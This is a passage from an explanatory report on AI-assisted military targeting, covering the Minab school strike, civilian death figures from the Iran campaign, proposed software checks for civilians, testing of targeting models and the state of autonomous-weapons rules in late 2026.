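Albergotti's sources blame people. They argue that analysts missed changes in the images and failed to record public information about the school, and that AI could have taken in far more of that information. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, reached a similar conclusion, although he had no inside knowledge of the strike. The database entry had been wrong for years before the rush to war, which supports their view. A program that compared target coordinates with an ordinary online map might have flagged it.

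One weakness in their argument is that the US military's most advanced targeting software was already in use and raised no alarm. Additional AI could have protected the school only if the Pentagon had chosen to build it and made staff act on its warnings. Albergotti also published in March, months before officials described the inquiry in detail. His sources knew how the military usually chooses targets, but often had to say what "would have" happened in this case.

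The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times put more weight on haste. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which created urgency and left less time to settle the target list. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, has warned that reliance on machine output could cut short human review. Striking more targets also leads to more mistakes if the error rate stays the same.

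But the first day's pace of firing cannot itself have been the problem, because the missiles struck about an hour into the operation and planners must have chosen the school beforehand. A basic check was also possible for a list of 1,000 targets. Searching online for five minutes to see what stood at each location would have taken 83 hours in total, or just over ten hours each for eight people. A search that short might have missed the school, but a command planning a war could have spared eight people for a day. Shanahan himself told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

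So the two explanations cover different stages. Without the wrong entry there would have been no reason to strike the school, and people created and preserved that entry. Haste, staff cuts and misplaced trust in Maven may explain why nobody corrected it in the last days before the war. How much each of these mattered depends on records that the Pentagon has and outsiders do not:

| Record | Would point to bad data | Would point to haste or reliance on Maven |
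|---|---|---|
| Date and length of the last review | Staff examined the site without time pressure and still missed the school | Staff approved it in the final days after a very short look |
| Vetting request | Intelligence agencies vetted the site and passed it | Centcom skipped vetting to save time |
| Maven's activity log | Reviewers opened the images and misread them | Reviewers approved the site without opening them |
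| Instructions to Maven's users | Staff knew they had to check the data themselves | Staff were told, or left to assume, that Maven checked it |
| Errors among the other targets | Equally common in entries prepared slowly | More common in entries finished in a hurry |

Amnesty International has asked investigators to examine how AI may have affected each step, from intelligence gathering to precautions. Another test would be to run the February target list again with two groups of analysts, one using Palantir's new check and the other working without it but with more time. If the software flagged the school and few other sites, Albergotti's sources would have a good case. If the second group found the school only because they had another hour, the case against the pace of planning would be stronger.

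### The toll of the whole campaign

The Minab strike was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026), an Associated Press report. The UN mission also blamed the United States for an attack the same day on a sports complex and homes in the town of Lamerd, which killed at least 21 civilians. The US military denies carrying out the Lamerd attack.

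GICJ, a human rights organisation in Geneva, reported a statement to the UN Human Rights Council in March that American and Israeli strikes across the whole campaign had killed over a thousand civilians. This figure is rough, and the final number is probably higher because the main campaign continued until a ceasefire in April. The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026) describes smaller American strikes since then, some of which the military never announced.

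Hegseth said in November that the campaign had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Radar Online's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026). The resulting ratio of about one civilian death for every 13 targets is unreliable because the deaths include those caused by Israel and stop in March, while the targets appear to be American ones and cover a longer period. The ratio also doesn't measure deaths per strike, since several missiles may hit one target. Minab alone would account for about 16% of a thousand deaths, so any average would depend heavily on a single mistake.

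These figures therefore cannot be used to estimate civilian deaths per strike, or to determine whether Maven made the average strike safer or more dangerous. For Somalia, Airwars at least had a dated list of strikes with a toll for each. A comparable list for Iran would have to separate American from Israeli attacks and identify the targets that Maven had recommended.

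## Under what conditions could automation reduce civilian harm?

Targeting staff make mistakes that a machine might catch, so researchers spent years proposing automated checks for reasons to reject a target before Palantir added one. Several such tools now exist, but no published field result shows that any has reduced civilian deaths. A tool that makes each strike safer can also make strikes quicker to approve, so its effect on civilian harm depends on what a military does with the time it saves.

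### The case for automation

The best-known argument, made by Ronald Arkin, is that machines would not kill out of fear or revenge. A soldier at a checkpoint has a few seconds to decide whether an approaching car contains a bomb, and he may die if he waits. A robot could let the car come closer, because if there were a bomb, the army would lose only a machine. Arkin argues that robots could one day obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect.

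Lewis and Ilachinski report that US forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys in the first half of 2005 by firing at people who seemed threatening. Soldiers tended to fire from much further away than self-defence required. Casualties fell significantly after US forces changed their procedures in mid-2005, without using robots.

Fear also explains only some mistakes. The drone crew that misread the Uruzgan convoy was in Nevada, in no danger. People also sometimes hold their fire when the rules would let them shoot. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when insurgents attacked it from buildings in a town. As he recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman decided against it because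 they feared for the residents. A gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. A machine that fired whenever the rules allowed would have dropped the bombs, although its programmers could have given it stricter rules.

Lewis and Ilachinski make a more modest case, in which people still decide whether to shoot and software alerts them to civilians they have missed. Their proposals draw on an analysis of several thousand incidents. They note that a precision-guided bomb does not protect civilians whom its crew has mistaken for fighters, so better weapons cannot replace better identification. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) similarly suggested that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, could fill gaps in human attention.

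Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), which advocates for civilians, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help "militaries improve their track record on civilian casualties". She also saw a tension between the speed AI offers and the time needed to find out who lives around a target.

### Software that looks for civilians

The simplest tool searches a map for places such as schools, hospitals and housing within a set distance of a proposed target. Palantir demonstrated this "collateral concern check" in June 2025, eight months before the Minab strike. Users choose the distance and which lists to search, but the software always includes the No Strike List, the American record of protected sites. Palantir acknowledges that this list can be out of date, and suggests adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. Public accounts of the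 Minab strike do not show whether staff ran this check.

The search radius strongly affects how useful the warnings are. Suppose a city has five schools, clinics and similar sites per square kilometre, scattered at random. A search within 500 metres would flag 98% of targets, and staff would soon learn to dismiss the warnings. A search within 30 metres would flag about 1.4% of targets, or 14 in a list of 1,000, which staff could investigate by hand. The narrow search suits cases like Minab, where planners aimed at the school itself, but planners still need the wide search to estimate collateral damage. Neither search will find a school that is missing from every list.

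Lewis and Ilachinski also propose software that compares the images used for a collateral damage estimate with newer ones and flags changes, such as extra vehicles beside a building. This works only if the older image predates the change, which was probably not the case at Minab. Another proposed program would warn a crew when the car on screen is no longer the one they began following, for example because two white cars passed under the same bridge. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a pilot matched a threat report to the wrong location and hit both civilians and friendly troops.

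Other software is designed to recognise the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, which mark medical staff and buildings as protected. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, Australia's armed forces have found this useful in field experiments. Create, an Australian engineering magazine, reports that a program called Athena AI identifies hospitals and protected symbols "at very high probabilities", but the article is a promotional profile of the inventor and gives no test figures.

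In April 2026 Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* pointed out that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers. A program trained mainly on threats may confuse aid workers with fighters, because both travel in armoured convoys, work from guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. The article proposes that a program should fail its test if it recommends a strike where a protected emblem is present. It also speculates that an algorithm may have matched the water containers in the 2021 Kabul strike to an old car-bomb pattern, but offers no evidence and concedes that outsiders cannot know how the military selected the target.

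Lewis and Ilachinski would have the software alert a person instead, because a building with a red cross on its roof may have lost its protection, or fighters may have painted the cross themselves. The two proposals are compatible if a person can still nominate the site as a target after checking it. *A next generation protective emblem* considers emblems that machines could read as signals, with encryption and authentication to make them harder to fake. Most civilians display no emblem, though, so these measures would not have helped the pupils at Minab or the villagers at Tokhar.

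Civilians also die when a strike cuts off their power or water. Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* describes how a model could forecast the effects of striking an electrical substation that serves both a military site and a city. The model would represent the load on the grid, simulate several outages, and estimate how long each would last and which hospitals and pumping stations it would affect. Engineers already use such models for civilian grids. Suppose the model forecasts a ten-day outage, and the main hospital has generator fuel for four days. The commander would then expect the hospital to be without power for six days, and might look for a way to cut power only to the military site.

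Armed forces have published little about their own versions of these models. Wartime data are also poor, because residents improvise repairs and aid workers use routes that aren't in any database, so a forecast can look more precise than it is. Geairon thinks such tools still raise the standard of care expected of commanders. An officer who has seen the six days on a screen could hardly claim afterwards that they were unforeseeable.

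### Test results so far

In 2024, researchers in Canberra showed participants simulated battlefield scenes and asked them whether to shoot. Athena AI labelled the people and objects on the screen for only some of these decisions. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that the labels had no significant effect, good or bad, on the choices. The scenes were straightforward and participants felt confident in what they saw, so the labels added little. Participants also couldn't tell from a label such as "person" whether somebody was a fighter. Labels might be more helpful or more misleading in a confusing scene.

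The Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes an AI assistant that the centre helped connect to Maven. In an Army exercise, the report says, the assistant cut the time that staff needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97%.

The annual report does not say whether the validated information was more accurate. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, object that saving time is not the same as improving quality, and that nobody has independently verified the claim. The centre also built a map layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment. A defence official told Turse that it offered a "better layer of protection", but the Pentagon has not published how many mistakes the layer has prevented.

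### When safer strikes kill more people

The main objection to all these tools is that commanders will use the time saved to carry out more strikes. In the invented figures below, software halves civilian deaths per strike, but the military strikes three times as often. The last column assumes that the software also locates targets well enough for the military to stop using unguided bombs.

| | Before | With the software | With the software and only guided weapons |
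|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes per month | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Civilian deaths per month | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Civilian deaths in a year | 480 | 720 | 360 |

In the second column, total deaths rise by half. With three times as many strikes, the total would fall only if the software cut deaths per strike by more than two-thirds.

One reply is that heavier bombing could end the war sooner. At 60 deaths a month, the heavier campaign would have to end the war in less than eight months to kill fewer people than the slower campaign kills in a year. David Deptula, the retired general who objects to zero-casualty limits, says planners told him in 2015 that getting a target in Syria approved could take more than 45 days. If fighters use those weeks to kill civilians, a quick strike may save more people than it kills. Another reply, illustrated in the last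 column of the table, is that using fewer unguided weapons could reduce civilian harm by more than the additional strikes increase it.

Both replies are possible, but there is little evidence for either. In Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Airwars, as cited by Shoker and Dorsey, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths there in the first 40 days of the war. The fighting did not end quickly, since the April ceasefire fell apart in July. But a slower campaign might have lasted even longer, so this war alone cannot show whether faster strikes shorten wars. The argument about guided weapons also depends on having enough guidance kits, and a longer list of targets uses them up sooner, as may have happened in Gaza.

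The objection has less force against software that can only remove targets, such as a map check that takes a school off the list. Even this software can lead to more strikes if the time needed for vetting had limited their number. A staff that vets targets in two minutes instead of an hour could spend the time saved on doubtful cases or vet 30 times as many targets. The protective effect is therefore most reliable if the commander separately limits the number of strikes.

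The kind of war matters too. Deptula supports using these tools in campaigns like the one in Afghanistan but thinks they would not apply in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. An anonymous Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in such a war speed would put civilians at much greater risk and jamming could also send weapons off course.

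### Five safeguards

A military could require, say, 30 minutes of review for every target. Völkerrechtsblog notes that the law sets out no general list of measures that attackers must take before each strike, and it does not set a minimum review time. With 12 reviewers working eight hours a day, the requirement would limit approvals to 192 a day, which addresses the worry about volume. But reviewers could wait out the half hour if they had nothing new to examine.

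Troops under fire would need an exception, but it would have to end when the emergency did. Lewis and Ilachinski found that some air strikes in Afghanistan began in self-defence but continued after the danger had passed, without the approval that an offensive strike required. Commanders may also object that targets will escape during the wait, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military cannot choose a faster method and then use the resulting time pressure to excuse skipping checks.

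**Independent evidence.** Reviewers could be required to have at least one source that the software had not used before approving a target. This probably does the most to catch misidentified civilians, but it takes surveillance time. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that integrated displays make it hard to see where data came from. Three entries on a screen may all come from one informant, so the display should show the origin of each. Commanders can also relax the requirement under pressure, as Israel did when it reduced the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one.

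A test of overall accuracy can hide how often a program mistakes civilians for fighters. If a program wrongly flags none of 300 civilians in a test, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, it would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 civilians it screened. Testers would need about 3,000 civilian cases without a single error to lower that upper limit to 0.1%.

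The civilians in the test must also resemble those in the war zone, including people easily mistaken for fighters, such as taxi drivers and aid workers. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. An article in Just Security recommends that regional commanders certify, before deploying a system, that its testers have accounted for local conditions.

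**Logs of AI use.** Just Security also wants Congress to make the Pentagon disclose which targeting algorithms, if any, played a part in each incident of civilian harm, even if they only supported a human decision. This would fill the largest gap in the evidence on Somalia and Iran. But a record of harmful strikes cannot show whether AI made strikes safer on average, because it leaves out the strikes that harmed no civilians. A log of every recommendation would allow that comparison and show how often reviewers rejected one. The Pentagon could keep the log secret and still give its inspector general access.

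**Investigation after strikes.** In late 2008 the international force in Afghanistan began tracking civilian harm in a spreadsheet, at first to rebut outside allegations. Analysts then looked for patterns in the incidents, and from 2009 commanders changed their guidance, partly because of this work. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year, though the war was also changing. In January 2011 the analysts noticed that several types of operation were harming civilians more often. They warned headquarters, which changed its practices, and the rates fell again.

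In May 2026, by contrast, Admiral Cooper of US Central Command said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions in Iran. Turse reports that Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there, and that the Pentagon has barred the remaining staff of its civilian protection centre from investigating major ones, including Minab. This also weakens the other safeguards, because unless somebody finds out who died, nobody can tell from a log which recommendations were wrong, and testers cannot learn which civilians the software tends to misidentify.

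### Testing language models

Large language models such as Claude are harder to test than a program that recognises trucks. Testers can count a truck detector's mistakes because it gives a limited set of answers, whereas a language model writes free text and can state an error with confidence. Human Rights Watch says engineers have difficulty applying formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended, to systems that work with probabilities. They rely mainly on simulations and trials, which cover only some of the situations that arise in war.

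Shoker and Dorsey argue that existing tests also measure the wrong things. AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover the law of war or military decision support. Companies usually test a model in a controlled setting, which reveals little about how a tired officer will treat its summaries after reading hundreds of them. Many models are also optimised to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to them. Shoker and Dorsey want tests of the whole system in use, including the data, the display, the staff, the chain of command and the pace of work.

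Researchers could test how a model's summaries affect officers' judgement of targets. They could give teams of officers 200 target files and plant a contradiction in 20 of them, such as a school's web page in a file that describes a barracks. Half the teams would receive the model's summaries, and all would work at a wartime pace. The researchers would count how many contradictions each team caught and how many valid targets it rejected. They would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

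Shoker and Dorsey would require proof before deployment that a system can operate within the law. But there is no reliable error rate for human targeting, so there is no established standard that a model must improve on. The error rate of teams working without the model would provide one.

### The rules in late 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised substantially in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's April article, it also requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous weapon. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It barely covers software that only recommends targets, because its subject is weapons.

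The Pentagon adopted its plan for protecting civilians in 2022 after damning press reports on air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, according to Just Security. The DoD Inspector General (2026) counted 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, despite slow hiring and weak oversight. That month, two senior officials proposed major changes to the plan.

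As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on these proposals, but parts of the department had ended funding for the civilian harm database, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. The civilian protection centre shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. The plan largely lapsed, though nobody formally cancelled it, and the department fully met none of its objectives. The inspector general warned that the department might not comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

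International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference.

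Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, also lists Israel as an opponent and reports around 100 supporters. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a treaty. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

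The Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons, so even a strict treaty would probably not cover the Gospel, Lavender or Maven as long as a person formally approves each strike. Governments discussed the wider military uses of AI separately, at informal UN exchanges in June 2026, where Human Rights Watch asked them to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they had put safeguards in place. It is unclear whether such a pause would rule out a map check that can only remove targets.
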